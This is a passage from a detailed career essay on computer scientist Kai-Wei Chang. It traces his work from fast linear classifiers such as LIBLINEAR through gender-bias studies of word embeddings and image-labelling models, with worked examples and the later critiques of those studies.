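# Kai-Wei Chang: career and path to research on bias in language technology

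## Taiwan and Illinois, 2003–2015: fast algorithms for large data

Kai-Wei Chang is a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He works on machine learning and natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Part of his research is on social bias, meaning systematic differences in how a system treats or portrays social groups, such as women and men. An early example is a paper he worked on as a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research, about gender stereotypes in word embeddings (tables that give each word a list of numbers, so that words used alike get similar lists). Before that, Chang worked mostly on how to train models quickly on very large data.

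Chang's home page, *Kai-Wei Chang*, which has news up to April 2026, gives his present titles as professor of computer science and co-director of the UCLA DataX AI Technology Center. UCLA DataX's *Kai-Wei Chang* adds that he is an Amazon Scholar, an academic who works part-time on research at Amazon while keeping a university post. The dates of the earlier steps come from Chang's faculty profile, also titled *Kai-Wei Chang*:

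- 2003–2007: bachelor's degrees in computer science and in electrical engineering, National Taiwan University
- 2007–2009: master's degree in computer science, National Taiwan University
- 2010–2015: doctorate in computer science, University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign
- 2015–2016: postdoctoral researcher, Microsoft Research New England
- 2016–2017: assistant professor, University of Virginia
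- 2017 onwards: UCLA, at first as assistant professor

The UCLA researcher's author page in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of papers on computational linguistics, has a note about other people named Kai-Wei Chang. One is a speech researcher in Taiwan who co-edited the proceedings of ROCLING 2025, a conference on computational linguistics and speech processing. A search by name can easily mix up the two.

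### Linear classifiers and LIBLINEAR

A linear classifier is a program that sorts items into classes using a weighted sum of their features. In a spam filter, the features might be words, with a positive weight for "lottery" and a negative one for "agenda". The program adds up the weights of the words in a message and marks the message as spam if the total is above zero. Training means finding good weights from messages that people have already sorted.

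The calculations used to classify text are simple, but the amount of data makes the task difficult. One standard collection, rcv1, holds 677,399 Reuters newswire stories and 47,236 features, but the average story has only about 73 nonzero features. Computer scientists call such data sparse. Chih-Jen Lin's machine learning group at National Taiwan University already had a popular classification program, LIBSVM (its co-author C.-C. Chang is not Kai-Wei Chang). LIBSVM trains support vector machines, classifiers that look for a boundary with a clear margin on both sides. It can draw curved boundaries, but to do so it compares training examples in pairs, which takes far more computation when there are hundreds of thousands of examples. For documents, a curved boundary is rarely worth the extra computation, because there are so many features that a flat one does about as well.

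Fan, Chang and colleagues (2008), in *LIBLINEAR*, presented a library for exactly this flat case. The five authors, Rong-En Fan, Chang, Cho-Jui Hsieh, Xiang-Rui Wang and Lin, were all in Lin's department. The library looks for the list of weights w that makes this quantity as small as possible:

½ w·w + C × (sum of the losses over all training examples)

The first term, half the squared weights, keeps the weights small. A loss is the penalty for handling one example badly, and C sets how much the losses count relative to the first term. In the L1-loss support vector machine, an example with features x and label y (either +1 or −1) has the loss max(1 − y(w·x), 0). This loss is zero if y(w·x) is at least 1, which means the example is on the right side by a large enough margin. Otherwise, the loss is the amount by which y(w·x) falls short of 1. The L2-loss version squares this amount.

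Fan and colleagues reported that LIBLINEAR trained on more than 600,000 rcv1 stories in several seconds, while a general solver such as LIBSVM took several hours. The library's home page at National Taiwan University gives a smaller comparison, with the exact commands needed to repeat it. On 20,242 stories, a round of cross-validation (training and testing on rotating parts of the data) took 345.6 seconds with LIBSVM and 2.9 seconds with LIBLINEAR. Accuracy was 96.8% with LIBSVM and 97.0% with LIBLINEAR.

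### How dual coordinate descent works

Much of that speed comes from a method that Hsieh, Chang and colleagues (2008), in *A Dual Coordinate Descent Method for Large-scale Linear SVM*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Coordinate descent means improving one number at a time while holding all the others still. "Dual" refers to a second way of writing the same problem. Instead of one weight per feature, the dual has one number αᵢ per training example, which measures how hard that example pulls on the boundary. The weights follow from these numbers: w is the sum of αᵢyᵢxᵢ over all examples. For the L1 loss each αᵢ must stay between 0 and C, and the task is to minimise

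f(α) = ½ w·w − (sum of all αᵢ)

If only one αᵢ moves, f is a parabola, and a single line of arithmetic gives its lowest point. The procedure below is for the L1 loss without a bias term. (A bias term in this literature is a constant added to every score. It has nothing to do with social bias.)

1. Set every αᵢ to zero, which makes w zero as well.
2. Take an example i and compute the slope G = yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − 1. The slope is negative if the example scores less than it should.
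3. Replace αᵢ by αᵢ − G/(xᵢ·xᵢ), the bottom of the parabola. If the result is below 0, use 0, and if it is above C, use C.
4. Add (new αᵢ − old αᵢ)yᵢxᵢ to w, so that the weights stay in step.
5. Go on to the next example. After a full pass, shuffle the order and start again, until no αᵢ has any useful move left.

For an example with x = (1, 2), y = +1 and C = 1, the weights start at w = (0, 0), so the score is 0 and G = −1. The squared length x·x is 1 + 4 = 5, so the new α is 0 + 1/5 = 0.2, which is within the limits. The weights become 0.2 × (1, 2) = (0.2, 0.4). The example now scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1, so its loss is zero and a second visit would change nothing. With C = 0.1, the limit would have stopped α at 0.1, giving weights of (0.1, 0.2) and a score of 0.5. This would leave a loss of 0.5 in exchange for smaller weights.

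The program saves computation in steps 2 and 4. A solver that worked out the slope from the α values alone would have to compare example i with every other example, which for rcv1 means reading some 50 million nonzero entries. Because the program keeps w up to date, it needs only the 73 or so nonzero features of example i. This shortcut exists only for flat boundaries. Lin and others had tried to speed up LIBSVM-style solvers for the linear case in 2004. Hsieh and colleagues explain that this attempt missed the shortcut because it updated all the slopes at every step, which is sensible for curved boundaries but wasteful for flat ones.

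Hsieh and colleagues also proved that the method reaches the best solution. After some number of passes, each further pass shrinks the remaining gap in f by at least a fixed factor. If that factor were one half, ten more passes would cut the gap about a thousandfold. Users also don't have to choose a step size, often the fiddliest part of rival methods, because the parabola determines it.

To compare their solver with earlier ones, they measured how many seconds each program took to come within 1% of the best objective value, using the L1 loss and C = 1. Among the earlier solvers, Pegasos takes small steps along an estimated slope, and SVMperf approximates the problem with a growing set of flat cuts.

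| Data set | Examples | Features | Dual coordinate descent | Pegasos | SVMperf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| news20 (news documents) | 19,996 | 1,355,191 | 0.5 s | 10.3 s | 20.0 s |
| rcv1 (Reuters stories) | 677,399 | 47,236 | 2.6 s | 21.9 s | 72.0 s |
| yahoo-korea (Yahoo! documents) | 460,554 | 3,052,939 | 8.3 s | 79.7 s | 656.8 s |
| a9a (census records) | 32,561 | 123 | 0.2 s | 1.1 s | 6.0 s |

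The inventors ran these timings themselves, though they released the code behind them. LIBLINEAR also won the linear support vector machine track of an open large-scale learning challenge at ICML 2008. When there are many examples and few features, it makes more sense to adjust the weights directly than to use the dual method. On the a9a dataset with the L2 loss, for example, the dual method took 0.4 seconds, while two older solvers took 0.1.

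In 2008 Hsieh, Chang and the others timed solvers on a9a, a set drawn from the "Adult" census data. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using features that include sex and race. Researchers on algorithmic fairness later made Adult one of their standard test cases.

### Was LIBLINEAR undergraduate work?

Chang probably worked on LIBLINEAR as a master's student, though people often describe it as undergraduate work. The paper went to the journal in May 2008 and appeared in August, when, according to his faculty profile, he was in his master's program.

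The software is older than the paper. SHOGUN, a machine learning toolbox that reuses the code, preserves a copyright notice for "The LIBLINEAR Project" that starts in 2007. Version 1.0 used a Newton method, which uses the curvature of the objective as well as its slope. Lin, Ruby Weng and Sathiya Keerthi had published that method at ICML 2007, without Chang. Chang's earliest dated contribution is a 2007 technical report, with Hsieh and Lin, on coordinate descent for the original rather than the dual form of the problem. It became Chang, Hsieh and Lin (2008), *Coordinate Descent Method for Large-scale L2-loss Linear Support Vector Machines*, which was submitted in January 2008 and published that July. This first method could not handle the L1 loss, and it had to read the data feature by feature, whereas programs usually store data example by example. The dual version removed both limits. Hsieh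 and colleagues used LIBLINEAR 1.22 in their tests only as the source of the older Newton solver. By 3 September 2008, when Lin (2008), in *LIBLINEAR*, announced version 1.32 on a site for open-source machine learning software, the library used dual coordinate descent for the L1 loss.

So at most the 2007 report counts as undergraduate work, and Chang may have already begun his master's when it was written. The journal papers date from his master's years. It is less clear how the five authors divided the programming. The speaker's biography for his Microsoft talk, *Practical Learning Algorithms for Structured Prediction*, describes him as one of the main contributors, which seems fair, since he is listed second among the authors.

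Lin's group still maintains LIBLINEAR, releasing version 2.50 on 29 December 2025, and other programmers have written interfaces for languages such as R, Julia and Ruby. Most people who run the library today probably don't know its name, because they use it through other software. According to Chang's page for the LIBLINEAR paper, it is the linear support vector machine in scikit-learn, a Python toolkit that many students use in their first machine learning course. Nmap, a program for scanning computer networks, includes a copy in its source code.

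### Data too large for memory

Dual coordinate descent is designed for data sets that fit entirely in memory, but by the end of the 2000s data sets were increasingly too large for that. In slides from 2011, Chang illustrated the trend with the KDD Cup, a yearly data-mining contest. Training on the contest's data took 40 megabytes of memory in 2004, 1.6 gigabytes in 2009 and 10 gigabytes in 2010. When the data don't fit in memory, most of the running time goes to reading them from disk, so a clever update rule helps little.

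Hsiang-Fu Yu, Hsieh, Chang and Lin tried to reduce the time spent fetching data in *Large Linear Classification When Data Cannot Fit In Memory*. Their method, block minimization, splits the data into blocks small enough for memory, then loads each block in turn and uses it to improve the model. Because loading a block is slow, the program does a good deal of work on each one before loading the next. They tested the method on data 20 times larger than memory, and the paper won the best research paper award at the 2010 KDD conference, a leading meeting on data mining.

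In an FAQ posted at National Taiwan University, the authors conceded that such techniques are unnecessary in many cases, usually when the data are of good quality, because one can train on a sample and lose little accuracy.

Chang began a doctorate at Illinois in 2010 under Dan Roth, a specialist in machine learning for language, and continued this work there. Plain block minimization treats all examples alike, but most lie far from the boundary and have little influence on its final position. In *Selective Block Minimization for Faster Convergence of Limited Memory Large-Scale Linear Models* (2011), Chang and Roth therefore split the memory in two. One part holds a fresh block from disk, and the other caches examples from earlier blocks that lie close to the current boundary, since these are the most likely to move it. The program trains on both parts together with LIBLINEAR, then picks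 the examples to keep and loads the next block. The method still converges to the best solution for the entire data set, regardless of how the cached examples are chosen.

In the slides for the paper, Chang (2011) reported a test on a spam-filtering collection of 350,000 examples with 16.6 million features. The data needed 16.7 gigabytes of memory, and the computer had 2. Each program could read the data only once, as in a stream. Vowpal Wabbit, a package that learns from one example at a time, reached 98.42% accuracy in 507 seconds. A version of Pegasos adapted to blocks reached 97.87% in 479 seconds. Selective block minimization matched the reference model's 99.55% in 565 seconds, 484 of which were spent reading the file. It took about a minute longer than Vowpal Wabbit and reduced errors from roughly 16 per thousand to between four and five.

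In a separate comparison with repeated passes over the same collection, Chang included a version that filled its cache with randomly chosen examples. It was still faster than plain block minimization, so keeping some old examples helps even when they are chosen at random. Choosing examples near the boundary made the method faster still.

### From classifiers to language

Chang had until then used text mainly as a source of large test sets. Under Roth, he took up problems where language itself is the difficulty. These required structured prediction, which means predicting several connected outputs together, such as all the labels of one sentence or image, instead of one at a time. A simple case is a program that marks each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. The right label for "watch" depends on the labels around it, so the program scores whole sequences of labels. With ten possible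 labels, a ten-word sentence has ten billion possible sequences. Training adds more computation, because the program typically has to search for the best-scoring sequence repeatedly as its weights change.

At Illinois, Chang also worked on coreference resolution, the task of determining which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. In "Maria rang Ana because she had lost the keys", a program must decide whether "she" is Maria or Ana. Such decisions depend on one another. If "the senator" is Smith, and Smith is "she", then "the senator" is "she" too, and a program that judged each pair separately could give contradictory answers. Chang later used this task to measure gender bias.

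In November 2014 Chang gave a common description of all this work in *Practical Learning Algorithms for Structured Prediction*, a talk at the University of Maryland (Chang, 2014). He argued that a learning algorithm can shrink its problem by carefully selecting and storing samples, structures or latent items. A structure is a complete output, such as one labeling of a sentence, and a latent item is a part of the answer that the training data leave unmarked. The spam experiment had applied much the same idea to single examples rather than whole sentences. Chang applied it to structured prediction and to online clustering, in which a program groups items as they arrive, and reported state-of-the-art results on several language tasks. He also helped develop Illinois-SL, a software package for structured learning.

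The stated aim had also grown. The LIBLINEAR paper was meant to make learning with huge data easy. Chang opened the slides *Practical Learning Algorithms for Structured Prediction Models* with a dream of systems "able to read, to see, to talk, and to answer questions". By 2014 he had a working knowledge of the language tasks in which he and others would soon look for bias, though the Maryland summary does not mention fairness.

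Besides the KDD prize, Chang's student awards include the C. L. and Jane W. S. Liu Award from the University of Illinois in 2013 and a Yahoo! Key Scientific Challenges award. His UCLA profile dates the Yahoo! award to 2010, but the biographies for his Maryland and Microsoft talks give 2011. The later year is perhaps the better guess, because the biographies were written much closer to the event, while he was a doctoral student.

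He also spent four summers as an intern. The first was at Google Taiwan in 2008, the summer the LIBLINEAR paper appeared. The other three were at Microsoft: the Cloud and Information Services Lab in 2012, the machine learning group at Microsoft Research Redmond in 2013, and Microsoft Research New York in 2014. When Chang finished his doctorate in 2015, he returned to Microsoft to work at its New England laboratory.

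## Microsoft Research, 2015–2016: gender stereotypes in word embeddings

At Microsoft's New England laboratory, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, Chang worked on word embeddings with Adam Kalai and James Zou of Microsoft and Tolga Bolukbasi and Venkatesh Saligrama of Boston University. It was his first work on social bias.

Researchers liked to show that a word embedding could solve puzzles such as "man is to king as woman is to what?", where the answer is "queen". According to Kalai, the project began one afternoon in early 2016, when he and a group of colleagues at the Cambridge office tried "doctor" in place of "king" and got "nurse". They then wrote a simple program to find more such pairs, and it produced numerous sexist stereotypes. He told this story some years later in a Microsoft blog post, *What are the biases in my data?*, without naming the colleagues. In an earlier account for the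 Social Media Collective, *amplifying and neutralizing gender bias using machine learning algorithms* (2016), he listed Chang among the five people who "stumbled across" the finding. He also credited three social scientists, Nancy Baym, Tarleton Gillespie and Mary Gray, with inspiring the team to dig deeper.

Each person's contribution is harder to establish. Bolukbasi is the first author and Chang the second, but neither of the team's two papers from 2016 specifies what each author did. Gates Cambridge, the scholarship program that had supported Zou, reported in its news item *Are computer algorithms sexist?* that Bolukbasi led the work. The team used a linear support vector machine to sort words, and it had to reduce an optimization problem involving a table of 400,000 by 400,000 numbers to one of 300 by 300. This mathematics is close to Chang's earlier work, but there is no direct evidence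 that he was responsible for it.

No talk or interview has turned up in which Chang explains why he took up the subject, in English or in Chinese, where his name is 張凱崴. *Hands-on Tutorial* (Chang, Bolukbasi and Saligrama, 2018) gives only the general reasons that language programs may learn stereotypes from their data and that widespread use can amplify them. The lecture slides *Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (Chang, 2024) start with coreference resolution, his subject under Roth, then turn to a system that handles "his" better than "her". The slides connect his earlier work with his work on bias, but he doesn't say in them that one led to the other. The linguistics podcast Talk the Talk interviewed Chang at a conference in Melbourne in 2018 but has posted no transcript.

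### Words as lists of numbers

The team mainly studied a public embedding that Google researchers had made with a program called word2vec. The embedding gives each of 3 million words and phrases a list of 300 numbers, learned from about 100 billion words of Google News articles. The program uses only information about which words occur near which others, so "nurse" and "doctor" get similar lists.

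Each list can be pictured as an arrow. If every arrow has length 1, the similarity of two words is their dot product, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The dot product is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. The differences between arrows also carry meaning. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives an arrow close to "queen", which is how a program solves the analogy puzzle.

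Embeddings were useful as a ready-made component for other programs. For example, a search engine could use one to infer that a page about JavaScript might interest someone looking for a computer programmer. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues imagined two student web pages that differ only in the names John and Mary. The search engine would rank John's page higher because the embedding places computing terms closer to male names. In an earlier workshop paper, *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2016), they said they did not know whether any mainstream search engine used embeddings in this way.

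The longer paper credits Ben Schmidt, who had independently found gender bias in embeddings shortly before the team did and proposed a simpler way to remove it in an October 2015 blog post.

### Finding and measuring the gender direction

To measure bias, the team needed a direction in the 300-dimensional space that stood for gender. The difference between a single pair of words, such as "she" and "he", is an unreliable guide because words can have other uses. "Man", for example, is also an exclamation and a verb. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, including she–he, mother–father and Mary–John, and computed the difference within each. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the direction along which these differences varied most. This direction accounted for most of the variation, and they called it the gender direction, g.

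The dot product of a word with g measures how far the word leans towards one gender. A lean is part of the meaning of "mother" but not of "receptionist", so the team counted only the second as bias. They measured direct bias as the average size of this lean over words that ought to be neutral. It came to 0.08 for 327 occupations, where 0 means no lean.

To test whether these leanings matched human stereotypes, the team hired workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Ten workers judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, male or neutral. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' positions on the line from "she" to "he", where 1 would be perfect agreement. The team called this correlation strong, but it is closer to moderate. The embedding's most female occupations were homemaker, nurse and receptionist,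 and its most male were maestro, skipper and protege. A second embedding, which other researchers had trained on web pages with a different method, ordered the occupations in much the same way (a correlation of 0.81), so the result was not specific to Google News.

For the analogies, the team's program searched for pairs of words x and y whose difference ran nearly parallel to the difference between "she" and "he". It gave each pair the score

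cos(she − he, x − y), if the distance between x and y is at most 1, and 0 otherwise

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two differences, which is 1 when they are parallel. The distance limit excludes pairs of largely unrelated words. Ten workers then judged whether each of the 150 highest-scoring pairs made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. A majority found 29 of the pairs (19%) stereotyped. All ten workers objected to midwife–doctor, and nine to sewing–carpentry. They accepted many others, such as queen–king, as appropriate.

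### Neutralize and equalize

The team's main debiasing method, which has two steps, needs a list of words that are gendered by definition, such as "grandmother" and "king", so that it can preserve their gender. The team picked 218 such words by hand, with the help of dictionary definitions, then trained a linear support vector machine on them to extend the list to 6,449 of the full 3 million words.

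**Neutralize** removes the gender component from every word that should be neutral. For a word w, that component is w_g = (w·g)g, and the new arrow is

w ← (w − w_g) / ‖w − w_g‖

The double bars mean length, so the division brings the arrow back to length 1.

**Equalize** deals with pairs such as he–she. It makes the two words identical in everything except gender, and places them at equal distances on either side of the neutral point. Let μ be the average of the pair, μ_g its gender component, and ν = μ − μ_g what is left. Each word w of the pair then becomes

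w ← ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) × (w_g − μ_g) / ‖w_g − μ_g‖

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose g = (1, 0), he = (0.8, 0.6), she = (−0.6, 0.8) and programmer = (0.6, 0.8). The similarity of "programmer" is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 to "he" and −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28 to "she".

Neutralizing sets the first number of "programmer" to zero, leaving (0, 0.8), which is then scaled to length 1, giving (0, 1). The word is still not neutral, with a similarity of 0.60 to "he" and 0.80 to "she", because the two pronouns also differ in their second number, which is unrelated to g.

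Equalizing fixes that. The average of the pronouns is μ = (0.1, 0.7), so ν = (0, 0.7). The square root of 1 − 0.49 is about 0.71, which gives he = (0.71, 0.7) and she = (−0.71, 0.7).

| Similarity of "programmer" | to "he" | to "she" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| After neutralizing | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| After both steps | 0.70 | 0.70 |

When the team ran its analogy program again on the debiased embedding, workers judged 9 of the top 150 pairs stereotyped, or 6%. (The paper gives the threshold as five votes out of ten, but its published ratings produce the reported counts of 29 before debiasing and 9 after only with a threshold of six. With five, the counts would be 38 and 13, still a large drop.) For "he is to doctor as she is to what?", the answer changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on standard tests of embedding quality barely changed.

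Equalizing also removes useful differences between words. For example, one can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" it. The team therefore offered a softer version, based on the method in its workshop paper, that balances reducing bias against preserving the original similarities. This version removed less of the stereotyping.

The team's public statements did not quite agree on the use of debiased embeddings. In *He's Brilliant, She's Lovely*, an NPR story carried by Connecticut Public, Kalai said that computer scientists should not choose which biases are good or bad, and the reporter wrote that the team was deliberately not offering debiased embeddings. But in their paper, Kalai, Chang and their coauthors advise readers to "err on the side of neutrality" and use the debiased embeddings they provide.

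### Did debiasing only hide the bias?

In his 2016 post for the Social Media Collective, Kalai wrote that gender associations between professions, names and sports could be removed "with a touch of a button". In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg praised the 2016 paper for bringing the problem to researchers' attention, but objected to its definition of bias and argued that most of the bias remains. Neutralizing removes one direction out of 300. "Nurse" is then no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", because those words resemble it in many other directions. A program that learns from these similarities can still pick up the stereotype.

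They tested this on the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original embedding, leaving out words gendered by definition. A clustering program split the 1,000 words into two groups by similarity, without any information about gender. In a second test, they trained a support vector machine with a curved boundary on 1,000 strongly biased words and used it to predict the original leaning of 4,000 others. Random guessing would be right about half the time in either test.

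They also examined a 2018 method by Jieyu Zhao, Chang and others that trains a new embedding and gathers the gender information in one reserved number, which users can drop. They compared this embedding with an ordinary one trained on the same text.

| Share of words matched to their original leaning | Without debiasing | With debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 method, clustering | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| 2016 method, trained classifier | 98.25% | 88.88% |
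| 2018 method, clustering | 100% | 85.6% |
| 2018 method, trained classifier | 98.65% | 96.53% |

These results are strong, though the test used the most biased words, where traces of gender should be easiest to find. The test also shows only that a program could recover the stereotypes, not that a hiring program actually does. It is still a convincing reply to the claim that debiasing removes gender associations.

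"Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?" (2016) had identified part of the problem, which it called indirect bias. For example, "receptionist" lies closer to "softball" than to "football", and by the paper's measure, gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". After debiasing, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations nearest the softball end of the softball–football axis. But the paper acknowledged that it had no true values to check such results against, and it gave a few promising examples, whereas Gonen and Goldberg later took measurements across thousands of words.

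Chang accepted the objection. In his slides for *What It Takes to Control Societal Bias in Natural Language Processing*, from about 2019, he cited Gonen and Goldberg for the point that removing bias completely from an embedding is "hard if not impossible". Under the heading "Should We Debias Word Embedding?" he also quoted a maxim from other researchers, "Awareness is better than blindness". He then discussed intervening elsewhere, in the training data and in the model's final predictions.

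### Do analogies exaggerate the bias?

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) also criticized the analogies that had made the work famous. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, they pointed out that the standard analogy program cannot return any word in the question. For "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", it cannot return "doctor", however unbiased the embedding is. When they removed this restriction, the program returned "doctor", and the result for "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" changed from "homemaker" to "computer programmer".

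Chang replied to this line of criticism on Twitter on 30 May 2019, in a post he keeps on his web page for the paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues. He wrote that an appendix had already discussed the problem, and that the team had designed a different algorithm because of it. The appendix does say this. The team's algorithm starts from only "she" and "he" and looks for both words of the second pair, so nobody has to choose a loaded word like "doctor" in advance.

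Nissim and colleagues agreed that this method leaves less room for subjective choices. But they noted that the analogy in the paper's title came from the standard method, and that in practice the team's own formula also never pairs a word with itself. The formula's results also depend heavily on its settings. For "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", it gives "midwife" with the paper's distance limit of 1 and a vocabulary of the 50,000 most frequent words. With a limit of 0.9 the answer is "nurse", with 0.8 it is "doctors", and with 100,000 words it is "gynecologist".

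The title analogy is poor evidence of bias, and the 19% figure depends partly on choices the team could have made differently. But the 19% figure does not depend on the title analogy, because "computer programmer" was too rare to be in the 50,000-word vocabulary. The occupation ratings do not involve analogies at all, and Nissim and colleagues agreed that embeddings contain human biases. In his slides, Chang also cited work from the same period that found in embeddings the kinds of associations psychologists measure in people with the Implicit Association Test. The test times how quickly someone links, for example, girls with reading.

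Most of this debate is now of historical interest, because language models have largely replaced the static embeddings of 2016, which give a word the same numbers in every sentence. A language model computes new numbers for a word each time, depending on the words around it, so there is no single set of numbers for "programmer" to correct. Chang's research has also moved on, and his UCLA group's publications page now begins with multimodal and multilingual large language models.

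## Virginia and the move to UCLA, 2016–2018: gender bias in image labelling and pronoun resolution

Chang became an assistant professor at the University of Virginia in 2016 and moved to UCLA in 2017. At Virginia he worked with Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist who studies images and language together, and with two students, Jieyu Zhao and Tianlu Wang. Mark Yatskar, then at the University of Washington, also joined the group. In the 2016 work, Chang and his colleagues had looked for bias in word embeddings, which are only a component of other programs. The Virginia group looked for it in the output of complete systems, first in programs that label photographs and then in programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to.

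### How the image study began

Press reports credit Ordóñez with noticing the problem first. According to the Washington Examiner's *‘Gender bias’?*, he noticed a pattern in image-recognition software and wondered whether he and other researchers were unconsciously putting their own biases into it. Her Agenda's *New Study Finds Machines Are Being Taught To Discriminate* (2017) reports, for example, that the software he was developing was more likely to link a photo of a kitchen with women.

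Ordóñez-Román's teaching slides, *Building Fair and Robust Representations for Vision and Language* (2019), fit this account. He describes an image-recognition project with Yatskar and two others, then introduces the gender problem with the words "However we kept running into this". Chang was not an author of that earlier project. So the question seems to have come from computer vision, and the best evidence of Chang's contribution to the study is the method the group used.

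### Measuring bias amplification

In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) examined two collections of photographs. In imSitu, each photo is labelled with an activity, such as cooking, and a table of who or what plays each role in it, such as the agent (the person cooking) and the tool. The group dropped activities that seldom involve people, such as "wagging", leaving 212 activities and about 60,000 photos.

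The other collection, MS-COCO, has labels for 80 types of object but not for gender, so the group inferred gender from the five captions that come with each photo. They looked for "man" or "woman" in any of the captions and removed photos whose captions mentioned both. They kept 66 objects that appeared often enough with people.

For both collections they counted how often each activity or object occurred with each gender. The bias score of an activity toward men is

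b(activity, man) = c(activity, man) / [c(activity, man) + c(activity, woman)]

where c is the number of photos. A score of 0.5 means an even split. In the imSitu training photos, men made up 33% of the people cooking. When the trained model labeled new photos, men made up only 16%. The paper puts the score toward women at 0.66 in training and 0.84 in the predictions, so the bias grew by 0.18. Bias amplification is this growth: the model shows a stronger link between a group and an activity than its training data contain.

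(The abstract describes cooking as "over 33% more likely" to involve women in the training set, rising to 68%. These are gaps in percentage points, 66 minus 33 and 84 minus 16. In the training photos, women were in fact twice as common as men.)

For each activity, the group took the majority gender in training and subtracted its training score from its predicted score. They then averaged these differences to get one figure for the whole collection. The difference is negative for activities whose bias shrank, so these can cancel out activities whose bias grew.

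A model can amplify a bias in its training data without having a bug. Suppose a photo is too blurred to tell whether the cook is a man or a woman. If two-thirds of the cooks in the training photos were women, a model gets the most answers right by labelling every blurred cook a woman, but this exaggerates the imbalance. The study used conditional random fields, which are structured prediction models that score an activity together with the people and objects in it. This helps the model recognize a spatula in a cooking scene, and it also lets the model use cooking as a clue to gender.

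On photos held back from training, the average amplification was 0.050 for imSitu and 0.036 for COCO. It was higher where the training data was strongly skewed toward one gender. For "serving", the share of men fell from 40% in training to 12% in the predictions, and for "tuning" it rose from 88% to 100%. About 46% of the imSitu activities and 66% of the COCO objects showed amplification.

### Putting limits on the gender ratio

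The group's remedy, RBA ("reducing bias amplification"), changes how a program chooses labels but not the trained model itself. For each activity, the share of men in the predictions has to stay within 0.05 of their share in the training data. For cooking, that means between 0.28 and 0.38.

A limit like this applies to the whole set of photos, so a program can't check it one photo at a time. Choosing the best labels for thousands of photos at once would be a huge calculation. Lagrangian relaxation avoids it by replacing each limit with a price for breaking it:

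1. Set every price to zero and label each photo separately, as usual.
2. For each limit, measure how far the predictions overshoot it and raise its price by a tenth of that amount. If there is room to spare, lower the price, but never below zero.
3. Adjust the model's scores by the prices and label each photo again. Repeat from step 2 until every limit holds, or stop after 100 rounds.

Suppose there are 100 cooking photos, and the model labels the cook as a man in 16 and a woman in 84. The lower limit for cooking is 0.28W − 0.72M ≤ 0, where M is the number of men and W the number of women. The left side is 23.52 − 11.52 = 12, the number of additional men needed to meet the limit. The multiplier for this limit rises from 0 to 1.2. In the next round, "man cooking" gains 0.72 × 1.2 = 0.864 points and "woman cooking" loses 0.28 × 1.2 = 0.336. A photo switches from "woman" to "man" if "woman"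 had scored less than 1.2 points higher, and the other photos keep their labels.

The group tested the remedy on photos it had not used for training or development. It measured accuracy on imSitu by how often the model got both the activity and a role right, and on COCO by mean average precision, a standard score for finding objects.

| Test photos | Average amplification | Limits broken | Accuracy |
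|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu, original model | 0.042 | 149 | 24.14% |
| imSitu, with remedy | 0.025 | 102 | 24.01% |
| COCO, original model | 0.040 | 38 | 45.40% |
| COCO, with remedy | 0.021 | 16 | 45.38% |

Amplification fell by 40.5% for imSitu and 47.5% for COCO, with almost no loss of accuracy. The abstract on Chang's page for the paper gives 44.9% and 33.3%, but the published figures match the test results. Many limits were still violated. The share of men among cooks rose only from 16% to 20%, short of the 28% that the limit required. The method also needs a large batch of photos to estimate the ratios, which makes it awkward to use in a program that receives photos one at a time.

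Much of the remedy comes from structured prediction, though the bias score only requires counting. Steps 1 and 3 reuse the ordinary search for the best combination of labels in the conditional random field, a structured model, so developers don't have to write a new one. Language researchers had already used Lagrangian relaxation to impose rules on single outputs, such as the translation of one sentence. Chang had also published on a similar technique in *Tractable Semi-Supervised Learning of Complex Structured Prediction Models* (Chang, Sundararajan and Keerthi, 2013), which was about learning from partly labeled data. Zhao and colleagues cite that paper as an example of limits that apply to a whole collection. The 2017 group used such limits to control gender ratios, whereas earlier researchers had used them to improve accuracy.

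This is the clearest technical link between Chang's earlier research and his work on bias, though the authors don't say which of them designed the remedy.

The paper won the Best Long Paper Award at EMNLP 2017, a major language processing conference held in Copenhagen that September. According to Georgia Tech's *Paper Co-Authored by IC Faculty Earns Best Paper at EMNLP 2017* (2017), the conference received 1,500 submissions and gave four best paper awards.

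### Problems with the measure

Four years later, Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky at Princeton re-examined the predictions that the 2017 group had released for COCO and found that the group's measure could get the direction of bias wrong. Men are 56% of the people pictured with ovens, so the 2017 measure treats ovens as leaning male. But men are about 71% of all the people in COCO, so ovens appear with women more often than chance would predict. The model exaggerated this link, lowering the share of men among people with ovens by 10 points, and the 2017 measure counted that as a reduction in bias.

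The measure also couldn't show where an error came from. Among people pictured with keyboards, the share of men rose from 70% in the training data to 83% in the model's predictions. The model could have wrongly added keyboards to images of men, or wrongly labeled people with keyboards as men. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) showed that the model labeled too many keyboard users as men, but predicted too few keyboards in images of men.

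Their replacement gives two figures, one for each direction. For a gender A and an object T, with a hat marking a prediction, they are

from gender to object: P(T̂ | A) − P(T | A)

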